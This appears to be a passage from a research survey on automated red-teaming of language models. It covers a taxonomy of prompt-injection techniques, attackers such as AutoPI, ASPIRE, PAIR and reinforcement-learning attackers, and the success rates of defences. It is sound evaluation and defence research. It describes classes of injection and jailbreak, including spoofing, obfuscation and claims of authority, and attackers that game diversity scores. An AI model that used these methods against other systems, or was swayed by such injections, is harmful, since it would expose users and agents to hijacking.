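Coverage also depends on what the list contains. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage of six categories of misbehaviour, such as leaking data and misusing tools, because its attacks on gpt-oss-20b caused at least one failure in each. A single technique could in principle cause all six, so full coverage of these categories is weak evidence that the attacks were varied. The list could also contain test formats, such as single messages and longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), found that testing models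 with both formats ranked them differently from testing with either alone.

### The weakest class

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, therefore treat robustness as a worst case. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker who uses only attacks of class c. If C is the set of all classes and S the set that a test includes, then

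min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C,

because leaving classes out can never lower the minimum. The two sides are equal only if the test includes the weakest class or another just as weak.

Suppose there are six classes of attack, and a model survives 99% of scenarios against five of them and 40% against the sixth. A tester who omits the sixth class will report a minimum of 99%, when the true minimum is 40%. A tester who includes it but averages the six results will report (5 × 99% + 40%) / 6, or about 89%. If only one scenario in twenty came from the weak class, the average over all scenarios would be about 96%. Testers have to report the result for each class to show the weakness.

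Even the true minimum can overstate the model's robustness, because an attacker can try several classes on the same scenario. In the example, the weak class breaks 60% of scenarios and each of the others breaks 1%. An attacker who tries all six breaks between 60% and 65%, depending on how much the scenarios they break overlap, so the model resists all six in only 35% to 40% of scenarios.

The formula also assumes the best possible attacker within each class, but real searches fall short of that. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker. When the attacker could only fake turns of the conversation, the model survived 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have faked turns, so the 60% is partly due to the attacker not exploring that technique thoroughly.

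### PIAtlas, a list of injection techniques

To measure coverage of attack kinds, researchers need a list of them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, propose PIAtlas, a list for prompt injections. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the injected text could change the model's response. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction it finds: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the situation and chooses a form of response. Each decision corresponds to one class of attack.

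The classes contain 34 techniques, which are divided into 131 sub-techniques. Labels apply to pieces of text, so one attack can belong to several classes. PIAtlas leaves out where the text appears, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. It also excludes jailbreaks that don't override an instruction from a developer or user, although many of its techniques came from jailbreak research.

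Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant and could revise their attacks against its defences. On a sample of 300, the model's labels agreed closely with those of one of the researchers. The table shows the share of templates that use each class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
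|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

Four benchmarks that researchers often use to test agent defences each covered only two to four classes, counting a class as covered if at least 5% of the templates used it. None included scenario framing, so a defence can do well on all four without being tested on that class. Under the formula, its true minimum could be much lower than the reported one.

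The competition shows that attackers facing a live defence used obfuscation much more than benchmark writers did. It is weaker evidence about which classes are dangerous, because only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and another competition succeeded, so the percentages mostly describe what people tried. The participants also all attacked one kind of application, and a coding agent might attract a different mix.

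### More successes or more techniques

AutoPI is an automated attacker that uses PIAtlas as its search plan. Its version of PIAtlas has 132 sub-techniques, because Damianakis and Psounis added an entry for a technique that had none. For each scenario, AutoPI first tries one known attack. An attacker model then writes an injection for every sub-technique and rewrites each failed one up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The maximum is therefore 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

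They compared this sweep with a simpler search that uses all its attempts to rewrite the known attack. Both searches targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads while it handles tasks such as banking and travel. After 529 attempts, the simpler search had broken 67.0% of the scenarios with 20 of the 34 techniques, while the sweep had broken 42.9% with 31 techniques.

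Rewriting had found all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, while the sweep had found 24 by then and continued to find more. Rewriting gets a good start when the known attack suits the benchmark, but 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from that attack. On a second benchmark, where the same known attack broke none of the 41 scenarios, the sweep did slightly better on both measures, breaking 14 scenarios to rewriting's 12.

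An attacker built from a taxonomy may score well on that taxonomy because of how it was built. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each successful text without telling the model which attacker had produced the text or which technique was intended. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since a larger set tends to contain more techniques. The next table includes three other automated attackers, PIMiner, AutoDojo and CtH. The last column gives the average distance between embeddings of the attacks, with the attacker's goal masked.

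| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | Techniques in 98 successes | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 |
| AutoPI, rewriting a known attack | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 |

The sweep still leads at equal numbers, but its margin over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. CtH, an attacker trained to succeed as often as possible, broke 84.1% of the scenarios using as much computation as the full sweep, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Together, the three other attackers found three techniques that did not appear in AutoPI's successes.

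These figures count only techniques that worked, so they depend on the target. The sweep used the same list against Claude Haiku 5.5 but broke only six of 97 scenarios, with nine techniques. Fewer techniques worked than the 31 that succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B because Haiku resisted more, not because the search was narrower. Qwen may still be vulnerable to the 54 sub-techniques that never worked on it, because the search stopped at the first success in each scenario and often didn't reach sub-techniques later in the list.

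The attacker model may also fail to carry out a plan to try everything. On the second benchmark, it failed to write a usable injection in 24% of the sweep's attempts because it declined some of the goals. A tester reporting coverage of what was tried should count the attacks that reached the target rather than those planned.

### Unique vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Google researchers, instead measures coverage by counting unique vulnerabilities. Each is a combination of consequence, injection method and environment for which at least one test succeeded. For example, sending an unauthorized email because of a planted calendar entry and sending one because of a planted web page would count as two vulnerabilities.

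ASPIRE keeps a map of how planted text might travel from a source, through the agent's planning, to an action. Its Explore component proposes tests for parts of the map with little evidence, and its Exploit component repeats and extends tests that look promising. The table shows what the components found separately and together in AgentDojo's environments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target.

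| Search | Successful tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit had the higher success rate of the two single searches but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The design partly explains this, because Exploit alone could only work on candidates from an initial survey of the agent. The combined search may also have had an advantage because each component proposed up to eight tests a round, so the two together could run twice as many as one.

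The measures also give different results for defences. He et al. tested three: Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text; MELON, which checks whether the agent would take the same action without the user's request; and PI-Guard, a trained detector. Damianakis and Psounis report how many of the 96 vulnerabilities each defence removed.

| Defence | Successful tests | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
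| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

MELON hardly changed the success rate but removed the most vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard lowered the success rate most. The percentages correspond to 7, 18 and 12 vulnerabilities, and repeating the search might well change how the defences rank. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

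The count of 96 cannot be turned into a share because nobody knows how many combinations could work. It also depends on how finely the researchers divide methods and consequences, so it cannot be compared with AutoPI's 31 techniques. He and colleagues do report shares of 98.4% and 100% for tools and environments, where the full list is known.

They also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread. If a share pₖ of them falls in category k out of K, the normalized entropy is

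−Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K,

which is 1 when every category has the same share and 0 when one category has everything. For consequences, it was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm. The figure for injection methods was nearly the same for both models, at about 0.77, so an attacker can vary its methods and still keep producing the same few consequences.

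### How surface edits inflate diversity

Measuring diversity by embedding distance requires no list of categories, which makes it convenient for automated attackers. The usual measure is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) reports embedding-based measures of attack diversity and style diversity alongside the success rate. It also includes sample attacks for readers to compare, because diversity is hard to measure.

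Average embedding distance can overstate the diversity of attacks, because an embedding reflects the whole text, including parts that have nothing to do with why an attack works. For example, 100 copies of one attack have an average distance of 0, but putting a different irrelevant passage in front of each copy moves the embeddings apart. Under the simplifying assumption that each new embedding is an equal mix of the attack and its passage, and that the passages have nothing in common with the attack or one another, any two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average distance therefore rises to 0.5, which is higher than the 0.47 of AutoPI's sweep, although there is still only one attack.

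Attackers trained to increase diversity have found shortcuts that raise their diversity scores. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on an attacker called RL-Hammer, which raised its score by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings. Neither change would count as a new technique in a measure of coverage.

Embeddings can also place similar attacks far apart. Damianakis and Psounis sorted the benchmark templates into ten clusters by embedding, after instructing the embedding model to represent how a prompt was built rather than the request it contained. The clusters reflected each benchmark's wording more than the techniques. Two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster in 98% of cases when they came from the same benchmark, but in only 0.3% when they came from different benchmarks, compared with 15% for random pairs.

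The scores also depend on the embedding model. With a second model, PIMiner's attacks scored 0.53 and those from AutoPI's sweep scored at most 0.50, reversing their order in the table above. Embedding distance is still a useful check on a taxonomy because it does not depend on anyone's categories, but a high score alone does not show that a tester has tried different kinds of attack.

### Comparing success rates between studies

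The success rates of AutoPI (42.9%) and ASPIRE (52.4%) on AgentDojo can't be used to tell which attacker is stronger. AutoPI's figure is the share of scenarios it broke within 529 attempts, while ASPIRE's is the share of individual tests that worked. The two attackers also targeted different models. AutoPI used the benchmark's user requests and attacker goals, but ASPIRE wrote its own and could have avoided hard goals. The same objection applies to ASPIRE's comparison with earlier attackers, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests but had to work with fixed user tasks.

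Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison, the first being that the studies must aim to measure comparable quantities. A study defines its quantity by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacks should represent, what resources the attacker has, and how it combines repeated attempts into one result. The comparison they re-examined, between the best of 392 responses and a single response, fails this condition. It is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

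Repeated attempts can account for most of an attack's apparent strength. One large study tested 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a single try of the plain request. On Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and the single plain try succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged a success. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the original gap probably came from repetition.

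The second condition is that the test accurately measures what it is meant to, which poorly chosen requests can prevent. The same study reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that two were clearly acceptable to answer under OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and one was clearly unacceptable. A model that answers most of them may be behaving as its developer intended.

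Judging errors can also make two equally safe models appear different. Suppose that half of the attacks on each model succeed and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it recognizes 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first model, it reports a 46% success rate. If the figures are 90% and 30% on the second, it reports 60%. Because equal accuracy doesn't prevent this, the paper recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. In one case it cites, judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for compliance but rarely made this error with other models.

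Comparisons are more reliable within a study that holds these things constant, as AutoPI's comparison of two searches largely does. Outside such studies, a difference of ten or twenty points may not reflect any difference in the safety of the models or the strength of the attacks.

### How instructions shape the search

In the Google DeepMind study *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out that testers with open-ended instructions tend to return to weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. Adding more testers may therefore only produce more of the same attacks.

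Weidinger and colleagues addressed this by generating the instructions from a list. Each of 225 testers received a random combination of a rule to make the model break, a level of hostility, a type of use and sometimes a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic. The researchers then sorted the resulting conversations by theme, together with samples from an Anthropic exercise, an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged for undesired behaviour. The table gives the number of conversations for four of the twenty themes.

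| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Gender and racial bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Account passwords and security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Images and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All twenty themes | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

The exercises concentrated on different problems, and STAR's focus matched its instructions, which emphasized stereotypes and hate speech. The exercises also differed in their participants and the models they tested, so the instructions may not explain every difference. The last column suggests that all three neglected images and software, which accounted for 13% of the conversations that users flagged but almost none of the testers' conversations. Some of those complaints were probably about poor answers rather than safety, but the exercises could not have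 shown which ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that a red team's composition and instructions can affect which risks it covers. To isolate the effect of instructions, Feffer, Qian and colleagues used an attacker model instead of human testers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms. They then took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for human testers and adapted each to three areas of harm at three levels of detail. The attacker model followed the resulting 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

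Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they did not. Both results are weak because examples and definitions varied only between the five original sets, which also differed in other ways. The researchers did control the level of detail, and its effect depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, success fell from 14.6% with a general instruction to 12.5% with a specific one. For psychological harm, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, but was only 16.0% at the intermediate level of detail.

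In their statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. A report of few failures may therefore reflect the red team's instructions nearly as much as the model tested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that red teams should publish, or at least describe, their instructions. However, the experiment measured success rates, not how many kinds of failure were found with each version. It also used only one attacker model, which followed instructions written for people, and people might be more willing to depart from them.

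### Kinds of attack that nobody has listed

The main objection to measuring coverage is that a list can contain only known kinds of attack, so full coverage could give false confidence. A model that resists every technique in PIAtlas may still fail against one that nobody has thought of, and its safety training is least likely to have prepared it for such attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six attack classes "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee". They say a seventh class would be justified by an attack that works through a mechanism outside the six, appears in at least three independent sources and calls for a different kind of defence. To test the coverage, they examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications of attacks. About half described how an attack is built, and all of those fitted the six classes. The rest described other things, such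 as the attacker's goal.

This test can't reveal an unknown kind of attack, because the earlier classifications also describe known attacks. The classes are also broad enough to include almost any attack, because the rules place any injection that fits no other class under instruction manipulation. A new kind of attack would therefore receive an old label until someone noticed that it worked differently. So covering all six classes is a modest achievement, and coverage of techniques or sub-techniques is more informative.

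PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the injected text reaches the model, but in many of the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, the attack worked because of how the text was delivered. None of the incidents needed more than three classes. Testing every technique in the body of an email would not show what happens when the same text is hidden in a web page.

Coverage figures also change as the list of techniques grows. AutoPI's sweep succeeded with 78 of 132 sub-techniques, or 59%. If researchers added twenty more sub-techniques and none of them worked, the figure would fall to 51% with no change in the attacker or the model. A single success counts as much as a hundred, so one mistaken verdict can add a technique to the count. If a judge wrongly accepted one failed attack in a thousand, a technique that never worked would have a 61% chance of at least one apparent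 success over 949 scenarios.

But every test has a limited range, whether or not the tester states it. If a developer reports only a low success rate, readers have to guess which attacks were tried. If the developer also reports the version of the list, the techniques tried, the number of attempts and the result for each class, readers can see which techniques or means of delivery are missing and test those themselves. Researchers have to estimate by other means how many failures lie outside the list.

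## How attack generation is automated

A red-teaming program finds only the failures that its method of search can reach. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, write the usual aim of that search as

max over x of E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x),

where x is the attack prompt, y the target model's reply and R(y) a judge's score for the harm in the reply. A single prompt can reach this maximum, and the formula gives no credit for a second prompt that works in a different way. Methods that produce varied attacks get the variety from something else, such as a list of topics, a grid of categories or an extra term in the reward.

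The table sorts the main published methods by what they look for and what they need.

| Family | What it looks for | Feedback | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test cases | Many prompts on a stated subject | A judge's verdicts, used afterwards to filter | Black-box |
| Optimizing token strings | A string that makes compliance more probable | Gradients or output probabilities | White-box or gray-box |
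| Revising after feedback | One working prompt for one request | Replies and scores during the attack | Black-box |
| Keeping an archive | The best attack of each listed kind | Scores, plus a label for each attack's kind | Black-box |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model with the highest average reward | Scores for thousands of attacks | Black-box |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | An attacker model that writes better attacks more often, but not exclusively | Scores for thousands of attacks | Black-box |

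### Writing many prompts and keeping those that work

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) established the basic method, in which one language model, the attacker, writes test prompts, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the attacker generates a large number of prompts and then filters them. The attacker gets no feedback while it writes that would push it towards one kind of prompt, so its prompts vary, but few of them work on a target with good safety tuning.

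Generating many prompts can make up for this. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B to write 1,000 prompts for each of 200 harmful requests. It scored the prompts on two small open-weight models and sent the best 30 for each request to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of the requests on GPT-4o and for 96.0% on Claude. Those 30 were selected from 1,000, and only one had to work, so the typical prompt was far weaker than these rates suggest. Filtering on small models also discards any prompt that would have worked only on the larger models.

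Most generators begin with a stored list of harmful requests and reword them, which keeps the results close to the list. Diao and colleagues instead gave the attacker model a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and had it write a request from that person's point of view. They also trained a verifier, a small model that predicts how many of six small open-weight models a prompt will break. They kept 820 prompts predicted to break all six and 6,342 predicted to break five, and tried them on eight larger models from 2024. The table compares the success rates with those of ReNeLLM, an earlier automated method, and four datasets that they class as human red-teaming.

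| Source of prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed, score six | 81.8% | 43.5% | 43.5–83.8% |
| AutoRed, score five | 77.7% | 29.2% | 29.2–82.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 74.9% | 9.7% | 9.7–81.3% |
| Four human datasets | 0–3.1% | 0–0.8% | 0–7.7% |

This does not show that programs write better attacks than people. The human datasets consist largely of direct questions, which developers may have trained their models on, while Diao and colleagues disguised their requests and discarded those likely to fail. Before that selection, their prompts did little better than the human ones. Prompts that the verifier scored zero worked on GPT-4o about 6% of the time, while versions that the attacker rewrote until they scored at least five worked 61.5% of the time. A fairer test would compare AutoRed with people who were trying to jailbreak the same models and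 could discard their failures.

ReNeLLM puts a request inside another task, such as completing code or filling in a table. Diao and colleagues suggest that it may succeed because such prompts are rare in safety-tuning data, which is the argument from mismatched generalization. They offer this only as a possible reason for one result, and they could not check it without the developers' data. ReNeLLM's low success rate on Claude is compatible with this explanation, since Anthropic may have trained on such prompts, but Claude's safety training may instead generalize better.

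Another of their tests separates recognizing harm from refusing. They asked each model whether a prompt might lead to an unsafe answer, without asking it to reply to the prompt. GPT-4o flagged 90.4% of the prompts with a score of five, yet the judge marked its replies to 77.7% of them as harmful. GPT-4o therefore gave replies marked as harmful to at least 68% of the prompts despite flagging them. DeepSeek's model flagged only 10.4%. The same attacks therefore seem to have succeeded for different reasons on the two models, but the test included no harmless prompts, and GPT-4o might have flagged many of those too.

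The search was still uneven without the stored list. Among the successful personas, 55% worked in healthcare, construction or manufacturing, about half had advanced skills, and only 2.4% had a negative attitude. Filtering for success had concentrated the prompts on polite technical questions from experts.

### Revising one attack after each reply

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open-weight models to find strings of tokens that made a compliant reply more likely. Some strings also worked on commercial models. The search mostly finds gibberish and misses fluent prompts.

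PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, need only the target's replies. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the reply and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. TAP branches into several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. Both adapt to the target as they search for one working prompt, but they start again with each request. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) describes the large number of queries as their main drawback.

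The success rates of PAIR and TAP depend heavily on the target model. On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, Ziakas and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 65.5% of the time on Vicuna 7B, a lightly safeguarded open-weight model, and 7.5% on Llama 2 7B. TAP's rates were 67.3% and 5.5%. Hu and colleagues report rates for PAIR of 39.0% on GPT-4o and 3.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search that learns from partial success gets little useful feedback when a model refuses every early version of a prompt in the same words.

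The successful prompts are usually readable and, like the results of AutoPI's rewriting search, tend to resemble whatever the search began with. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of attackers that develop their own strategies by trial and error. Such attackers can find something new, but they cover a limited range of meanings and may not try techniques that others have already documented.

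### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) works through a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. The program takes a stored prompt, has a language model alter it to fit a chosen cell, and keeps the new version if it beats the prompt already there. A mediocre attack can survive as long as nothing better turns up in the same cell, so the grid preserves variety that a single ranking by success would discard.

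Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined such an archive with trained attackers. Their grid has 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. An attacker receives a cell (c, s) as its assignment, and the reward for its prompt x is the average over the target's replies of

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y),

where the first two terms are a judge's probabilities that the attack fits the assigned harm and style, and r is the probability that the reply is unsafe. An attack that works in the wrong style earns almost nothing. The researchers trained four attackers, all starting from the very small GPT-2, and divided the styles among them according to which each attacker produced most. The table gives the share of cells that each method filled on three small open-weight targets.

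| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The winning method had an advantage because its reward was built around the grid the researchers then used to score every method. A filled cell also doesn't necessarily contain an attack that works. Prompts from the original benchmark data filled 12% of the cells for Gemma, but their unsafe scores totaled only 2.2, or about 0.12 per filled cell on a scale from 0 to 1.

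The gain came from spreading attacks over many more cells, as the attacks from Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming were not generally stronger than those from plain reinforcement learning. Its average score, meaning the total score divided by the number of filled cells, was lower on Llama (about 0.69 against 0.72) and Gemma (0.62 against 0.72), and higher only on Qwen (0.86 against 0.78).

The attackers might also have learned to exploit errors in the model that labelled their styles. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a different model relabel the finished prompts. Total scores fell by 2% to 10%, but those of the rival methods fell by similar amounts and the ranking stayed the same, which is good evidence against such exploitation. The grid is a more serious limitation. All 11 styles apply to single messages, so the archive has no cell for an attack that unfolds over a conversation. An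 attack in an unlisted style can enter only if it is labelled as one of the 11.

### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights, so the attacker retains what it learns during the search. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring prompts more probable. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the attacker's prompts readable and varied. Training can take tens of thousands of queries, but afterwards the attacker can write new prompts with little computation. GPT-Red uses this approach.

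*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, splits attack generation into two steps. First, a language model produces a long list of goals, each paired with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack succeeded. For prompt injection, a goal can be as harmless as getting the target to urge its user to exercise every day, and the judge checks whether the reply does so. The attacker then learns to write attacks for whichever goal it receives. The separate questions matter for prompt injection because no single classifier can recognize success at every goal an attacker might have. They also stop the attacker from seeking the same easily obtained kind of harmful reply for every goal.

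Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a trained attacker can pursue goals absent from its training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on one set of goals and held out another set that safety datasets rarely include. The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on the held-out goals. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, although it had not been the best on the researchers' validation set. For some goals, success peaked before training ended. A language model judged success on the training goals, while fixed detection programs judged it on the held-out goals, so part of the gap may come from the difference in judges.

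Hu and colleagues found a similar limit with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains on pairs of prompts and makes the successful one in each pair more likely. Training on nine categories of harm raised success by two to four times, including in five categories left out of training. But with more than about 3,000 examples per category, performance on the left-out categories began to fall as the attacker overfit to its training examples, a problem defenders also have.

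Prompt injection is harder to learn because the attacker often gets no partial credit. As *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains, an agent either makes the tool call the attacker wanted or it does not, and a reply that sounds more compliant may not be closer to producing that call. Most early attempts fail and so score zero. According to *PISmith* (2026), RL-Hammer, an injection attacker that Wen and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by training against several targets at once, including easier ones. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* succeeded 21.9% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist injection, while stored templates never succeeded.

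Reinforcement learning tends to miss techniques that never work in the first few thousand attempts. These techniques earn no reward, so the attacker does not learn to use them, even if a better version would have succeeded.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the target of training. They train the attacker to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to its reward,

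π(x) ∝ R(x),

so a prompt with half the reward should appear half as often. Suppose an attacker knows three prompts that work 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. To maximize average success, it would use only the first. In proportion to reward, it would use them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Its average success would fall from 90% to 70%, but it would go on exposing all three weaknesses.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied this to small models, with a 1.7-billion-parameter attacker and a 4-billion-parameter target. After ordinary fine-tuning on example attacks, the attacker succeeded 8% of the time, and its prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. After GFlowNet training and a final round of fine-tuning on its best attacks, it succeeded 79% of the time, and the similarity fell to 0.54. Success and diversity rarely rise together like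 this, but the researchers did not measure the effects of the two added steps separately or train the same attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison by Wang and colleagues fills part of that gap. They found that sampling in proportion to reward covered 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than training for success.

It still left at least a fifth of the cells empty. One likely reason is that the rule applies to prompts, not techniques. If one technique has a thousand working phrasings and another has ten, about 99% of the attacks will use the first, even if all the phrasings have the same reward. The choice of judge also matters. When Ozcam and colleagues switched to a different safety classifier in training, the English attacks became less successful but more varied, and the opposite happened with the Turkish ones.

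### Why rewarding only success narrows the attacks

Many recent attackers, RL-Hammer among them, use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request the attacker writes a group of prompts. Each prompt i has a reward rᵢ of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts its probability according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two prompts out of ten work, r̄ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4. The two successes have an advantage of 2 and become more probable, while the eight failures have an advantage of −0.5 and become less so. The successes get the same advantage whether they use two techniques or are near copies of each other. If all ten prompts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

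Small differences in success rate compound over rounds of training. Suppose an attacker starts by using two techniques equally often, and one works 60% of the time and the other 50%. Suppose also that each round multiplies a technique's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Real training is less regular, but in this example the better technique makes up 97% of the attacks after 20 rounds, even though the other still works half the time.

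The penalty for moving away from the starting model should prevent a complete collapse. The attacker that maximizes the penalized objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / λ),

where π_ref is the starting model, r(x) the prompt's average reward and λ the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, a prompt that works 90% of the time is favoured over one that works 60% of the time by a factor of only 1.35. With λ = 0.1 the factor is 20. A heavy penalty therefore preserves variety but gives up much of the gain in success, and researchers who want an effective attacker usually choose a light one.

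### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing as training went on. The experiment followed up a report from June 2026 by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who had seen an attacker lose diversity while it trained alongside a defender. Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the trained attacker with its untrained self. For each harmful request b, let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the attacks that the attacker writes for that request after u updates. Then

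ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its initial spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Because the comparison stays within each request, an attacker cannot raise its score by writing about many subjects.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. In each round the attacker trained twice, rewarded only for success, and the defender then trained once to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava repeated the process three times with different random seeds. The table gives the results after 12 rounds. Success means the first attack on a request worked against the original, untrained defender.

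| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept (ADR) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity kept, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common technique's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Across the three runs, the attacker's success rate rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points, while its diversity fell by 37% to 39%. In two runs, diversity first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value. No run met Tava's criterion for a clear reduction at the checks after four and eight rounds, so a developer who stopped early might have seen no loss of diversity.

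Part of the measured loss comes from attacks getting longer. Attacks in the first and third runs roughly doubled in length, and longer texts had more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss to between 28% and 32%. The confidence intervals then still lie below 1, so some narrowing remains, but they extend above the 0.75 threshold Tava had set.

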